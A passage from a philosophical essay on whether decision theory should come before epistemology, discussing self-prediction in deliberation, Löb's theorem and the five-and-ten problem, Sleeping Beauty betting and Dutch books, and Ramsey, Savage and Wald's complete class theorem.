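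The argument doesn't really depend on bets, because, as Herrmann points out, an agent who knows her own preferences and knows that she will act on them can work out what she will do without one. James Joyce answered in 2002 that the agent is certain of what she will do only once her deliberation is over. He also denied that certainty removes an option. Even if Tamsin is sure that she won't go to bed, she could change her mind, and doing so would give her new evidence about what she will do. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), also rejects the arguments for Levi's slogan. He thinks someone can be certain of choosing the red wine and still be able to choose the white.

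Herrmann objects that Joyce and Hájek credit the agent with a power that she is certain she will never use. Her certainty also creates a technical problem for the evidential rule, which uses credences conditional on each act. These are undefined for an act with a credence of 0, so if Tamsin is certain that she won't go to bed, the rule can't assign an expected utility to going to bed.

Herrmann holds that Tamsin can have credences about her options as long as she still has something to learn. She controls whether she goes to bed if the probability that she will do so rises as she learns things that make going to bed more desirable. At nine o'clock, her credence that she will stay up might be 0.7, because she doesn't yet know how good the next chapter is. Once she has taken everything into account, she is certain what she will do and has stopped deliberating. Herrmann accepts that, on this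 view, she never has more than one option open after she has finished weighing them.

Some of this dispute is about words. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, start from Frank Ramsey's account of credences as dispositions to choose among gambles. On that account, Tamsin can't have a credence about the choice she is making now, for the reason the tickets showed. But suppose she carries a phone that predicts her choices from her past behaviour. If we count the phone's forecasts among her credences, she does have one. Liu and Price conclude that the answer depends on what we mean by "credence" and "agent", and that the two sides agree on a more important point.

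### Freedom from the evidence

Suppose Tamsin has gone to bed early on nine of the last ten nights. Her flatmate should have a credence of about 0.9 that she will go to bed early tonight. Joyce holds that Tamsin herself need not have that credence. His evidential autonomy thesis says that a deliberating agent who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the earlier evidence about what she will do. Liu and Price think Ramsey and Levi would agree but would not call Tamsin's attitude a belief until she has decided.

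Joyce builds on David Velleman's 1989 paper "Epistemic Freedom". Velleman thought that people want to know what they are doing, and therefore tend to do what they expect to do. If Tamsin is almost equally inclined to read and to sleep, believing that she will do one may be enough to make her do it. If she knows this, she can form either belief without risk of being wrong. Velleman called this epistemic freedom, and held that decisions are beliefs of this kind. In his lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Holton describes an intention, on Velleman's view, as a belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief.

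Velleman used this to explain why people feel free. They notice that they could correctly say any of several things about what they will do, and wrongly conclude that several futures are possible. Fernandes explains that Velleman didn't think the feeling depends on ignorance. Even if all of Tamsin's evidence proved that she would go to bed, she would still stay up if she believed she would. Her freedom is limited, because she must have evidence that the belief would make itself true. If someone has glued her to the armchair, she can't decide to go to bed by believing that she will.

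Joyce's version concerns beliefs about decisions instead of beliefs about acts. He compares these beliefs to promises. Saying "I promise" makes it true that the speaker has promised, and on his view, an agent who believes during deliberation that she decides to go to bed thereby decides to go to bed. He adds a condition, Efficacy, that the agent is certain the decision would cause the act. He describes deliberation as a gradual change in confidence. If the two options look equally good, Tamsin is equally confident of deciding on each. If she then remembers an early meeting, her confidence that she will decide to go to bed rises, and when it reaches 1 she has decided. Joyce admits that this would be wishful thinking if the beliefs weren't self-fulfilling.

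Joyce insists that an agent's credence about her own act must not enter the calculation of expected utility. "I will probably go to bed, so I should" is always a bad argument. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he uses the freedom to believe what one likes about one's own acts to defend causal decision theory. He argues that an agent facing Newcomb's boxes can create evidence about her choice that outweighs any earlier correlation between her choice and the prediction. He therefore counts the problem as a real decision and as a counterexample to evidential decision theory.

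It is not obvious why self-fulfilment should free anyone from earlier evidence. Liu and Price imagine a coin with a sentence on each face saying that the coin landed with that face up. Whichever sentence lands face up is true, but if the coin is biased, we should still take the bias into account before the toss. They think deliberation is different because a person who deliberates stops trying to predict. When Tamsin asks herself "What am I going to do?", she treats it as the question "What should I do?" She answers it by thinking about the book and the meeting, not her record, and her answer also tells her what she will do.

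Fernandes argues that Velleman and Joyce confuse being justified in holding a belief once one has it with being justified in forming it. Her example is Carlo, a boy who has learned that he always gets whatever present he expects. His mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Any belief he forms about his present will be true and well supported once he has it, but Fernandes thinks he isn't justified in forming one, even if he knows about his mother's role. This is close to Antill's objection that knowing a belief would be true is not the same as finding out what is true.

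The verdict on Carlo is less clear if he does know how his mother chooses. Expecting a toy bear is then a way of ordering one, and nobody needs evidence that they will get a bear before they order it. But if this view is right, his desire for the bear, not his evidence, justifies his expectation. Anyone who defends Velleman this way accepts that desires can settle some beliefs.

Fernandes has another example that is harder to answer. Raamy is so stubborn that he would swim into a river full of crocodiles if he believed he was going to. He is also so frightened of crocodiles that he can't form the belief, and he knows it. He satisfies Velleman's condition for epistemic freedom, since the belief would make itself true, but he doesn't feel free to swim. So Velleman's account must also require that the person can form the belief, and Fernandes argues that this ability to believe at will is what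 Velleman was supposed to explain. She prefers to explain the feeling of freedom partly by ignorance, as Levi's conditions suggest. If a reliable friend convinces Tamsin that she will go to bed, she can keep deliberating on Velleman's account but not on one based on ignorance.

These views put belief and decision in different orders. For Levi, Tamsin first has credences about what would follow from each option, then decides, and only then has a belief about what she will do. For Velleman and Joyce, the belief is the decision, or at least part of it, so neither comes first. Demski's robot, whose motor responds to its own credence, works the same way. For Rabinowicz, Hájek and Herrmann, Tamsin can have a credence about what she will do before she decides, and the decision then changes it. Her desires don't settle her credence about tomorrow's rain on any of these views. But if Velleman or Joyce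 is right, ordinary decisions provide a belief that a person's evidence leaves open and her desires settle, so Garrabrant doesn't need magic to find one.

### Why an agent cannot know its own action

Garrabrant's definition of knowledge in terms of policies leads to a stricter result about agents and their own actions. The proof uses a symbolic version of the definition. Let E be the set of environments and A the set of possible actions, so a policy is a function from E to A, and let P again be the set of policies the agent could implement. A fact is a function φ that assigns each environment e a value from a set F. For the fact of whether the sky is blue, F contains only "yes" and "no".

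Now let c be any rule that assigns a policy in P to each value in F. The conditional policy built from c looks up the value of the fact in the environment and does what the matching policy does there:

p_c(e) = c(φ(e))(e).

The agent knows the fact if P contains p_c for every such rule c, that is, if P is closed under conditioning on the fact.

To ask whether an agent can know its own action, Garrabrant treats the agent as part of the environment. Each environment e then includes what the agent does in it, which we can write as act(e), so the agent's action is a fact like any other. Suppose the agent has at least two actions, a and b, and could implement the constant policies "always do a" and "always do b". Then it can't know its own action. The proof builds a policy that always does otherwise:

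1. Let c assign "always do b" to the value a, and "always do a" to every other value. Both policies are in P.
2. The conditional policy p_c therefore does b in environments where the agent does a, and does a in environments where the agent does anything else.
3. Suppose the agent implements p_c. Then act(e) = p_c(e) in every environment e.
4. If act(e) is a, then p_c(e) is b. If act(e) is not a, then p_c(e) is a. Either way, act(e) differs from p_c(e), which contradicts step 3.
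5. So the agent can't implement p_c, and p_c is not in P. Since c used only policies in P, P is not closed under conditioning on the agent's action, and the agent doesn't know its action.

The proof assumes that an agent can't implement a contradictory policy, but it assumes nothing about the agent's evidence or intelligence. It doesn't show that the agent lacks a credence about what it will do. Tamsin could be certain that she will go to bed, and be right, and still not know it in Garrabrant's sense, because she can't make her action depend on what her action is. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Levi and Joyce, although it matches Levi's view that an agent can't take its present action as given when choosing.

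The proof does not apply to an agent with only one possible action, but for a bad reason. The agent's conditional policies are all the same, so it counts as knowing every fact, including its own action. Garrabrant found this odd. A reader suggested also requiring that some policy in P act differently when the fact has different values, so that the agent could show its knowledge. Under that requirement, an agent with one action knows nothing that could have turned out differently.

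The policy of always doing otherwise also appears in arguments about free will. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who will see a machine's prediction of his next action and try to falsify it. If he succeeds, the machine can't show him an accurate prediction, however much information it has about him. The post adds that Bob could be his own prediction machine. He would then falsify any confident prediction he made about himself, much like Alice, who gets her promotion only if she doubts that she will. Someone who didn't show Bob the prediction could still predict his actions accurately.

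### Löb's theorem and the five dollars

Garrabrant's argument about spurious counterfactuals, one of his four further arguments for putting decision theory first, concerns agents that find out too early what they will do. It relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems that are strong enough to do arithmetic, and so can express claims about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for a statement S, it can prove S.

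By Löb's theorem, even a reliable system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because one might expect it to prove this for every sentence. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S". If L is provable, the system can prove both L and that L is provable, so it can prove S. The system can itself prove that if L is provable, so is S. Suppose it can also prove that if S is provable, then S is true. Then it can prove that if L is provable, S is true. This is L, so the system can prove L, and therefore S.

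A computer program has to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It is designed to get as much money as possible, and it has access to its own code and the payoffs. It spends a fixed time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10 and x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

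One would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10. But let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose S has a proof that the program would find.
2. Then the program takes the 5, because its code tells it to.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
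4. So if S has such a proof, S is true. The program's proof system can establish this by examining the code.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

If the program searches long enough, a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length applies, and the program finds a proof of S. It then takes the 5, because it has proved that taking the 10 would get it nothing.

The program has made no logical mistake, and S is true. But S is true only because the program doesn't take the 10, and the program doesn't take the 10 because it has proved S. Garrabrant blames spurious counterfactuals like this one on having the proof before the decision, though he adds that "before" here refers to some strange kind of logical time. His diagnosis fits the example. From the payoffs, the program can prove "if I take the 10, I get 10". Together with S, this implies that it doesn't take the 10, so once the program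 has proved S, it can also prove what it will do.

But an agent that finds out early what it will do comes to no harm unless it also uses the wrong kind of conditional. Someone who is certain that she won't put her hand in the fire can still conclude that the fire would burn it, because her certainty makes no difference to what the fire would do. The program instead compares its options using sentences that become true by default once it rejects an option, so the deeper fault seems to lie in how it treats conditionals. An agent that used Joyce's causal probabilities could be certain of taking the 5 and still see that taking the 10 would get it more. It is much harder to say what would follow from a different choice when the choice is the output of a known program, because a different output would contradict a mathematical fact.

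The main proposed repair leaves the conditionals as they are and changes what the program can prove in time. Researchers call it the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers race toward each other. Before comparing its options, the program looks for a proof that it won't take one of them. If it finds one, it takes that option at once. If its proof system proves only truths, it can never find a proof that it won't take the 10, because it would then take the 10 and make the proved statement false. A proof of S would quickly give it a proof that it won't take the 10, so it can't find a proof of S either. The same goes for every other sentence that would make it take the 5, so it finds none of them and takes the 10. The search for proofs about its own action has to cover slightly longer proofs than the search that follows, or the program could still act on a spurious proof.

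Another fix is to make the program occasionally choose an option at random. It is then never certain that it won't take the 10, so its expected winnings conditional on taking the 10 stay well defined. But it sometimes takes the worse bill, and those conditional expectations partly reflect the results of random choices, which could differ from the results of choosing the same option deliberately.

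The chicken rule puts rebelliousness like Bob's to good use. The program would do otherwise if it proved what it was going to do, so it can't prove this until it has decided. Levi thought a deliberating agent should be in this position. An observer can still run the code and see that it takes the 10. The rule supports Garrabrant's claim about order only for beliefs about one's own actions, because the program can work out the payoffs, and any amount of arithmetic, before it decides.

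## Sleeping Beauty and credences that depend on the decision rule

Garrabrant also argued that Sleeping Beauty calls for a choice of gambles, not a belief. In this puzzle, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday, and again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. After each awakening they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so she can't tell one awakening from another. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

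"Halfers" answer 1/2. Beauty's credence was 1/2 on Sunday, and they argue that waking tells her nothing new because she always knew she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer 1/3 because, if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

Adam Elga, who introduced philosophers to the puzzle in 2000, gave a further argument for 1/3. The researchers wake Beauty on Monday either way, so they could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. If she then learned that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely, because the fair toss would still be to come. If the coin lands tails, she has no more reason to think it is Monday than Tuesday. The three possible awakenings are therefore equally likely, and only one of them occurs if the coin lands heads.

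Beauty's credence in heads does not affect the coin, so it is not a self-affecting belief. Decision theory still comes before epistemology in the order of justification in this case if Beauty can work out which gambles to take without a credence in heads on waking, or if that credence gets its justification from the gambles.

### One bet and four ways to reason about it

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins 1 if the coin landed tails and loses x if it landed heads. She knows on Sunday that this will happen. A policy of always accepting would win twice on tails and lose once on heads, so its expected value is

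½ × 2 − ½ × x = 1 − x/2.

The best policy is therefore to accept whenever x is below 2, and she breaks even when x is exactly 2.

When she wakes, the expected value she assigns to the bet depends on her credence in heads and on her decision rule. A causal reasoner treats what she does on any other day as settled, so she counts only the current bet. An evidential reasoner takes her acceptance as evidence that she accepts on the other day too, because the two days seem identical to her. She therefore counts two wins if the coin landed tails.

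| Decision rule | Credence in heads | Expected gain from accepting | Accepts up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1/3 | 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × x | x = 2 |
| Evidential | 1/2 | 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × x | x = 2 |
| Causal | 1/2 | 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × x | x = 1 |
| Evidential | 1/3 | 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × x | x = 4 |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both follow the best policy because each counts the extra awakening once, the thirder in her credence and the halfer in the payoff. The causal halfer doesn't count it at all, so at x = 1.5 she turns down a policy that gains 0.25 on average. The evidential thirder counts it twice, so at x = 3 she follows a policy that loses 0.5 on average.

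Suppose Beauty accepts the bet up to x = 2 and we want to know her credence in heads. It is 1/(1 + x), or 1/3, if she is a causal reasoner, and 2/(2 + x), or 1/2, if she is an evidential reasoner. We can infer her credence from her bets only if we know her decision rule. A different bet may not help. If only Monday's bet counted, for example, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer would both accept up to x = 1.

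This supports part of Garrabrant's proposal, since people who disagree about what Beauty should believe can agree about how she should bet. The Sunday calculation removes the need for a credence on waking, but it still relies on beliefs she started with, including a credence of 1/2 in heads and a lot of knowledge about the experiment.

It also assumed that Beauty wants to maximise her average wealth. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) instead has her maximise the growth rate of her wealth. Suppose she can stake any share of her wealth on tails, at even odds, each time she wakes. Staking everything maximises her average wealth, leaving her with four times her starting wealth on tails and nothing on heads, but she maximises the growth rate by staking a third of her wealth each time. According to *Sleeping Kelly*, if Beauty has this second aim, she makes the same bets whether she plans them on Sunday or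 chooses them on waking.

### Bets that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers often take vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign of irrationality. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, a bookie sells Beauty a ticket that costs 15 and pays 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket that costs 10 and pays 20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she pays 25 and gets back 20. If it lands tails, she pays 35 and gets back 30.

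A causal halfer thinks each ticket is fair and would want to buy them all at a tiny discount. An evidential halfer refuses the tickets offered on waking because she expects to lose 20 on tails and gain only 10 on heads. The post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that the Dutch book doesn't show that halfers are irrational, and compares the case with Newcomb's problem.

As Conitzer reports, Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books, including in variants with other numbers of awakenings. Suppose each possible course of events has probability c before the experiment and includes N awakenings, at each of which the bet pays X. Both reasoners accept the bet exactly when the sum of c × N × X over all the possibilities is positive. The factor N comes from the causal thirder's credences and from the evidential halfer's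 calculation of the payoff. Briggs also found a Dutch book against evidential thirders. On these results, causal reasoners should be thirders and evidential reasoners should be halfers, so the right credence depends on the right decision rule.

The proof assumes that accepting a bet tells Beauty nothing about the coin, and that she bets the same way at all awakenings she can't tell apart. Conitzer points out that it also assumes she always wakes with the same information. He drops that assumption in a variant where Beauty always wakes on both days and sees the colour of her room. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

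If Beauty wakes in a white room, three possibilities are equally likely: it is Monday and a grey room will follow, it is Monday and a black room will follow, or it is Tuesday and she woke in a black room on Monday. Halfers and thirders agree that her credence that the second coin landed "opposite" should be 2/3. On Sunday, the bookie sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if that coin landed "opposite".

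| Second coin | Sunday ticket | Tickets on waking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

Everyone buys the Sunday ticket. In a white room, a causal reasoner refuses the second ticket because its expected value is 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2. An evidential reasoner takes buying it as strong evidence that she also buys in black rooms, since the rooms differ only in colour. She therefore counts a gain of 18 rather than 9 if the second coin landed "opposite", which makes the expected value 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She buys the ticket, and she buys it in a black room for the same reason, so she is sure to lose 2.

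An evidential reasoner can't avoid the loss by switching between halfing and thirding, because her mistake is not in her credences. When she is in the white room, she counts what she would gain from buying in a black room, but she has already ruled out the case where the only coloured room is black, which is where buying there would lose money. She could escape the Dutch book by denying that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer finds this implausible, and compares it to learning that Kim is kind to someone on her left but refusing to expect Kim to be kind to someone on her right. He also shows that the same bets guarantee a loss for two people with a shared bank account and no memory loss, provided each takes her own choice as evidence of the other's.

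### What a good payoff says about a credence

Causal thirders do better, at least in the games that Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, calls additive. In these games, Beauty's acts don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows when she does, and each act changes her total payoff by an amount that doesn't depend on her other acts. Conitzer proves that a causal thirder then always maximises her expected payoff, as calculated on Sunday before the experiment. This is because her credence in each awakening is proportional to the prior probability of the coin result that leads to it, which is also the awakening's weight in Sunday's calculation.

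A causal halfer sometimes earns less than she could. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can press Left, which pays 3 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays 2 if it landed tails. The halfer expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. Always pressing Left earns 1.5 on average, but always pressing Right would earn 2, because she wakes twice on tails and would be paid each time.

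Conitzer shows that testing credences by their results is unreliable outside additive games, so the fact that 1/3 leads to the best results does not prove it is the correct credence. James Shaw had designed a game in which thirders seem to do worse than halfers, and Conitzer replied with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times.

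Beauty assumes that she presses the same button on both of the other days. Pressing Right today then raises her total by $100, from $200 to $300 if she presses Left on those days and from $0 to $100 if she presses Right. A causal reasoner therefore presses Right every day and gets $100, although pressing Left every day would get her $200. Nobody disputes her credence of 1/3 in each day.

Conitzer then adds a biased coin. There is a 99% chance that Beauty plays this game and a 1% chance that she instead gets $100 each time she presses Left. With accurate credences, a causal reasoner presses Right every day and averages $99. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left every day and average $201. Anyone who thinks that good gambles justify credences must either accept that this obvious mistake is justified or give up causal decision theory.

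Even in additive games, a halfer can say that once Beauty is awake, she should care about what she now expects rather than what she would have planned on Sunday. Conitzer accepts that his theorem gives thirders some support but doesn't settle the dispute.

### Making the best policy causally rational

In Newcomb's problem, the policy with the best expected results is to take one box, but causal decision theory recommends taking both. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, investigate whether different beliefs about where one is could lead causal decision theory to recommend the best policy. The predictor might forecast a person's choice by simulating her, in which case she can't tell whether she is the simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box if she is the simulation,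 and costs her $1,000 if she isn't. With a credence of 1/2 in each, taking one box is better by $499,500 in expectation, so a causal reasoner will take one box.

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this also works for predictors and lookalikes that respond in other ways to the person's policy. A policy can include randomising, such as taking one box with a chance of 0.9. They call a policy causally rational if someone who expects to follow it has no causal reason to deviate. Earlier work had shown that thirding makes the best policy causally rational when everything that responds to the person is an exact copy of her. Cooper and colleagues extend this result to any response that a finite number of simulations could reproduce. If a response is merely continuous, simulations can approximate it, and causally rational policies in these models approach the best one. If the response also has a slope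 everywhere, some beliefs about where one is make the best policy exactly causally rational.

These beliefs can also make worse policies causally rational. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora is woken twice to decide, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. Dorothea thinks Theodora's chance of keeping quiet depends on her own, in the way it would if three simulations of Dorothea were run each time Theodora woke. She therefore has a credence of 1/7 that she is really Dorothea and 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations. Her best policy, keeping quiet with a chance of about 0.88, is causally rational. Always testifying is also causally rational, and so is keeping quiet with a chance of about 0.36, which is the worst policy she could follow. She still has to choose among the three, much as a FixDT agent chooses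 among fixed points.

Cooper and colleagues also give an impossibility theorem. When responses can jump, in some scenarios no reasonable theory of where one is always makes the best policy causally rational. In one version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the person's chance of taking one box is at least 0.9. Her best policy is to take one box with a chance of exactly 0.9, which secures the $1 million and still gets her the extra $1,000 a tenth of the time.

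She will randomise willingly only if taking one box and taking both look equally good to her. Her credence that she is inside the prediction must therefore make the possible effect on the million balance the $1,000. If we put $2,000 in the transparent box instead, the best policy is still 0.9, but the old credence no longer balances the two. Her belief about where she is would have to change with the amount of money at stake. Cooper and colleagues do not allow these beliefs to depend on utilities.

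### Choosing without a credence on waking

Armstrong (2011) offers a theory closer to Garrabrant's proposal, called anthropic decision theory. An agent first works out which other decisions are linked to its own. It then acts as if it controlled them all, and weighs the results by the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. Beauty's decisions on Monday and Tuesday are linked, so she repeats the Sunday calculation and accepts the original bet up to x = 2. If she also links her decisions in white and black rooms, she refuses the ticket that traps the evidential reasoner, because buying it every time has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3.

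The theory also explains how people with the same evidence can bet differently. The technical report *Anthropic Decision Theory* describes a variant without a Sunday, in which a coin toss determines whether one or two people come into existence, in separate but identical rooms. Suppose each can take the original bet. If they care about the total amount won, they should accept up to x = 2, since two people win on tails. If they care about the average, they should accept only up to x = 1. Someone who assumed that they were all selfish causal reasoners would infer that those who care about the total have a credence of 1/3 in heads and those who care about the average have a credence of 1/2, though the two groups differ only in what they want.

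Armstrong's theory still needs beliefs about which decisions are linked. He calls these "self-confirming linkings". If two agents believe their decisions are linked and both act on that belief, they will decide alike and the belief will be true. The theory therefore avoids one disputed credence by relying on a belief that affects its own truth. Armstrong claims only that following the theory brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

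Someone might object that credences are useful for more than choosing gambles, since Beauty can wonder how the coin landed even if nobody offers her a bet. A reader of the post *Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty* asked what outcome Beauty is supposed to maximise when people ask what she "should" believe. The reply was that the question is about what epistemic rationality requires, which might be accuracy or something else. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz argues, without mentioning gambles, that 1/2 is the most plausible answer if there are rational requirements linking a person's beliefs at different times, and that 1/3 follows if there are none.

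In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) notes that scientists use similar credences when they ask whether our universe is one of many or whether we live in a simulation, but she doubts that the credences can support these uses. She separates uncertainty about what the world is like from uncertainty about which of several identical observers in it you are. She argues that no principle of epistemic rationality fixes credences of the second kind, and that they just encode practical goals when we use them for betting. Beauty could then divide her credence in tails between Monday and Tuesday however she likes. But Adlam allows that there may be a rationally compelling credence about the coin itself, and she thinks her view implies that Beauty should keep her credence in heads at 1/2, even after learning that it is Monday. Her argument therefore supports Garrabrant's view about the day but not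 about the coin.

### When the coin depends on Beauty's credence

*Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty* also includes two cases in which Beauty's credence is self-affecting. In Sleeping Newcomb, a superintelligence predicts the credence p that Beauty will have in heads when she wakes, and weights the coin to match. In one version, the chance of heads is p. A halfer's credence on waking equals that chance, so every value of p is stable, as in Greaves's Leap case. A thirder gives tails double weight, so the credence she should have on waking is

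p/(p + 2(1 − p)) = p/(2 − p).

This equals p only when p is 0 or 1. A thirder who starts at 0.9 and keeps correcting her credence moves to about 0.82, then 0.69, and eventually approaches 0. Unless she starts out certain of heads, she ends up nearly certain of tails.

In the other version, the chance of heads is 1 − p, as in Greaves's Promotion case. The halfer's only stable credence is 1/2. The thirder's credence on waking should be

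(1 − p)/((1 − p) + 2p) = (1 − p)/(1 + p).

Setting this equal to p gives p² + 2p − 1 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is √2 − 1, or about 0.414. She can't reach this value by repeatedly correcting her credence, because a credence of 0.4 leads to about 0.429, which leads back to 0.4.

The post also applies a causal rule that treats the coin's weight as already settled and starts with all weights equally likely. Halfers then get 1/2 and thirders get 1/3 in both versions. The thirder's answer is unstable. In the version where the chance of heads is p, a thirder whose credence is 1/3 can infer that the chance is 1/3, and she should then lower her credence to 1/5.

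A halfer's stable credences are fixed points in the usual sense, because they match the coin's chance of heads. A thirder's credence of 0.414 matches the share of awakenings that follow heads, but the coin's chance of heads is about 0.586. An agent using FixDT would therefore need to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders before it could determine which credences satisfy the epistemic constraint. If Beauty wants the coin to land heads in this version, she is better off as a thirder, because the halfer's credence makes the chance of heads only 0.5.

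## What a decision rule must already assume

Garrabrant's broadest claim is that our reasons for forming beliefs in one way rather than another should come from decision theory, and he gives the complete class theorems of statistics as his model. The claim applies even to beliefs that don't affect their own truth. If he is right, a farmer whose beliefs have no effect on the weather should still weigh evidence about rain carefully, but only because doing so leads to better choices.

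### Credences derived from preferences

Ramsey (1931), in *Truth and probability*, worked out how to measure credences using only a person's preferences. His method begins with an "ethically neutral" proposition, which is one the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose someone would rather visit Cardiff than Amsterdam and doesn't care how a certain coin landed. She is indifferent between a gamble that gives her Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails, and a gamble that gives her the reverse. If P is her credence in heads, and c and a are the utilities of Cardiff and Amsterdam, then

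cP + a(1 − P) = aP + c(1 − P).

This rearranges to (c − a)(2P − 1) = 0. Since c and a differ, P must be 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* gives this derivation.

According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Ramsey then used propositions like this one to measure how much the person wants each outcome, and derived her other credences from the results. Let Amsterdam have a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1. If she likes Dublin exactly as much as the coin gamble between them, Dublin has a utility of 1/2. If she likes Bangkok exactly as much as a coin gamble between Cardiff and Dublin, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If she is also indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble that gives her Cardiff if it rained in Lisbon yesterday and Amsterdam if it didn't, her credence that it rained is 3/4.

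Leonard Savage gave the most influential version of this approach in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his framework, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. If someone is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if a fair wheel with ten slots lands on one of three chosen slots, her credence in rain is 0.3. Savage proved that if her preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, exactly one probability function, together with a utility function, ranks acts by expected utility in the same order as her preferences. One axiom requires that states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to which act she prefers.

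The uniqueness depends on assuming that a prize is worth the same to her in every state. If it is worth twice as much to her when it rains, and she is indifferent between winning it if it rains and winning it if it stays dry, her credence in rain is 1/3 instead of 1/2.

A bigger obstacle to using these results for Garrabrant's purpose is that preferences can be consistent even when the beliefs behind them rest on poor evidence. Someone who is 90% sure of rain because she dreamed about it can have consistent preferences, and Savage's method will give her a credence of 0.9. Ramsey himself distinguished a "lesser logic" of consistency from a "larger logic", which covers how to learn from experience.

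### The complete class theorem

Garrabrant's example is more promising, because it starts with how well choices turn out. One decision rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. A rule is Bayesian if it has the best expected result for some prior over the states. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under some weak conditions, for any rule that isn't Bayesian there is a Bayesian rule that does at least as well in every state. Later versions show that every undominated rule is Bayesian or a limit of Bayesian rules. According to Chaganty (1986), when the number of states is finite, most textbooks assume that the set of achievable risks (the expected losses of each rule in each state) is bounded and closed from below, which roughly means that it includes its lower edge.

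Suppose a farmer can plant one of three crops, and the payoff depends on whether the season is wet or dry. The payoffs are from the illustration in Demski's *Complete Class* (2018), and p is the farmer's credence in a wet season.

| Crop | Wet season | Dry season | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 1 | 1 + 9p |
| Millet | 1 | 10 | 10 − 9p |
| Beans | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Neither rice nor millet dominates beans, because each does worse than beans in one kind of season. But if the farmer tosses a fair coin to choose between rice and millet, her expected payoff is 5.5 in either season, so this mixture dominates beans. Beans are also never the best choice for a Bayesian, because rice has an expected payoff of at least 5.5 when p is 1/2 or more, and millet does when p is 1/2 or less. If beans paid 6 in either season, no mixture would dominate them, and they would be the best choice for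 any p between 4/9 and 5/9.

We can see why the two tests agree by plotting each option as a point, with its wet-season payoff on one axis and its dry-season payoff on the other. Mixing two options gives the points on the straight line between them, so the options and their mixtures form a solid shape. An undominated option lies on the upper right edge of this shape, so we can draw a straight line through it that keeps the shape on one side. The slope of that line gives a ratio between the two seasons' probabilities, and with those probabilities the option is at least as good as any other.

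The argument for putting decision theory first is that this theorem derives probabilities from payoffs, assuming only that nobody should choose a dominated option. Demski prefers it to Dutch book arguments, which rely on criticising people for bets they might never be offered, because the theorem concerns the decisions they actually face.

The theorem can even seem to produce rules of evidence. Suppose the farmer hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time in both wet and dry seasons. If she plants rice when it predicts a wet season and millet when it predicts a dry one, she averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 in either kind of season. If she does the opposite, she averages 2.8, so following the forecast dominates doing the opposite, whatever she believes about the season.

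However, this argument assumes that the forecast is right 80% of the time, which is a belief about the world. Demski thinks it strange to assume probabilities like this in an argument for using probabilities at all. He removes them by including observation errors in the description of each state. The farmer then has four states, because the season can be wet or dry and the forecast right or wrong. Doing the opposite of what the forecast suggests gets her 1 in the two states where it is right and 10 in the two where it is wrong. Following the forecast gets her the reverse, so neither rule dominates the other. Doing the opposite is now the Bayesian choice for someone who thinks the forecast is usually wrong.

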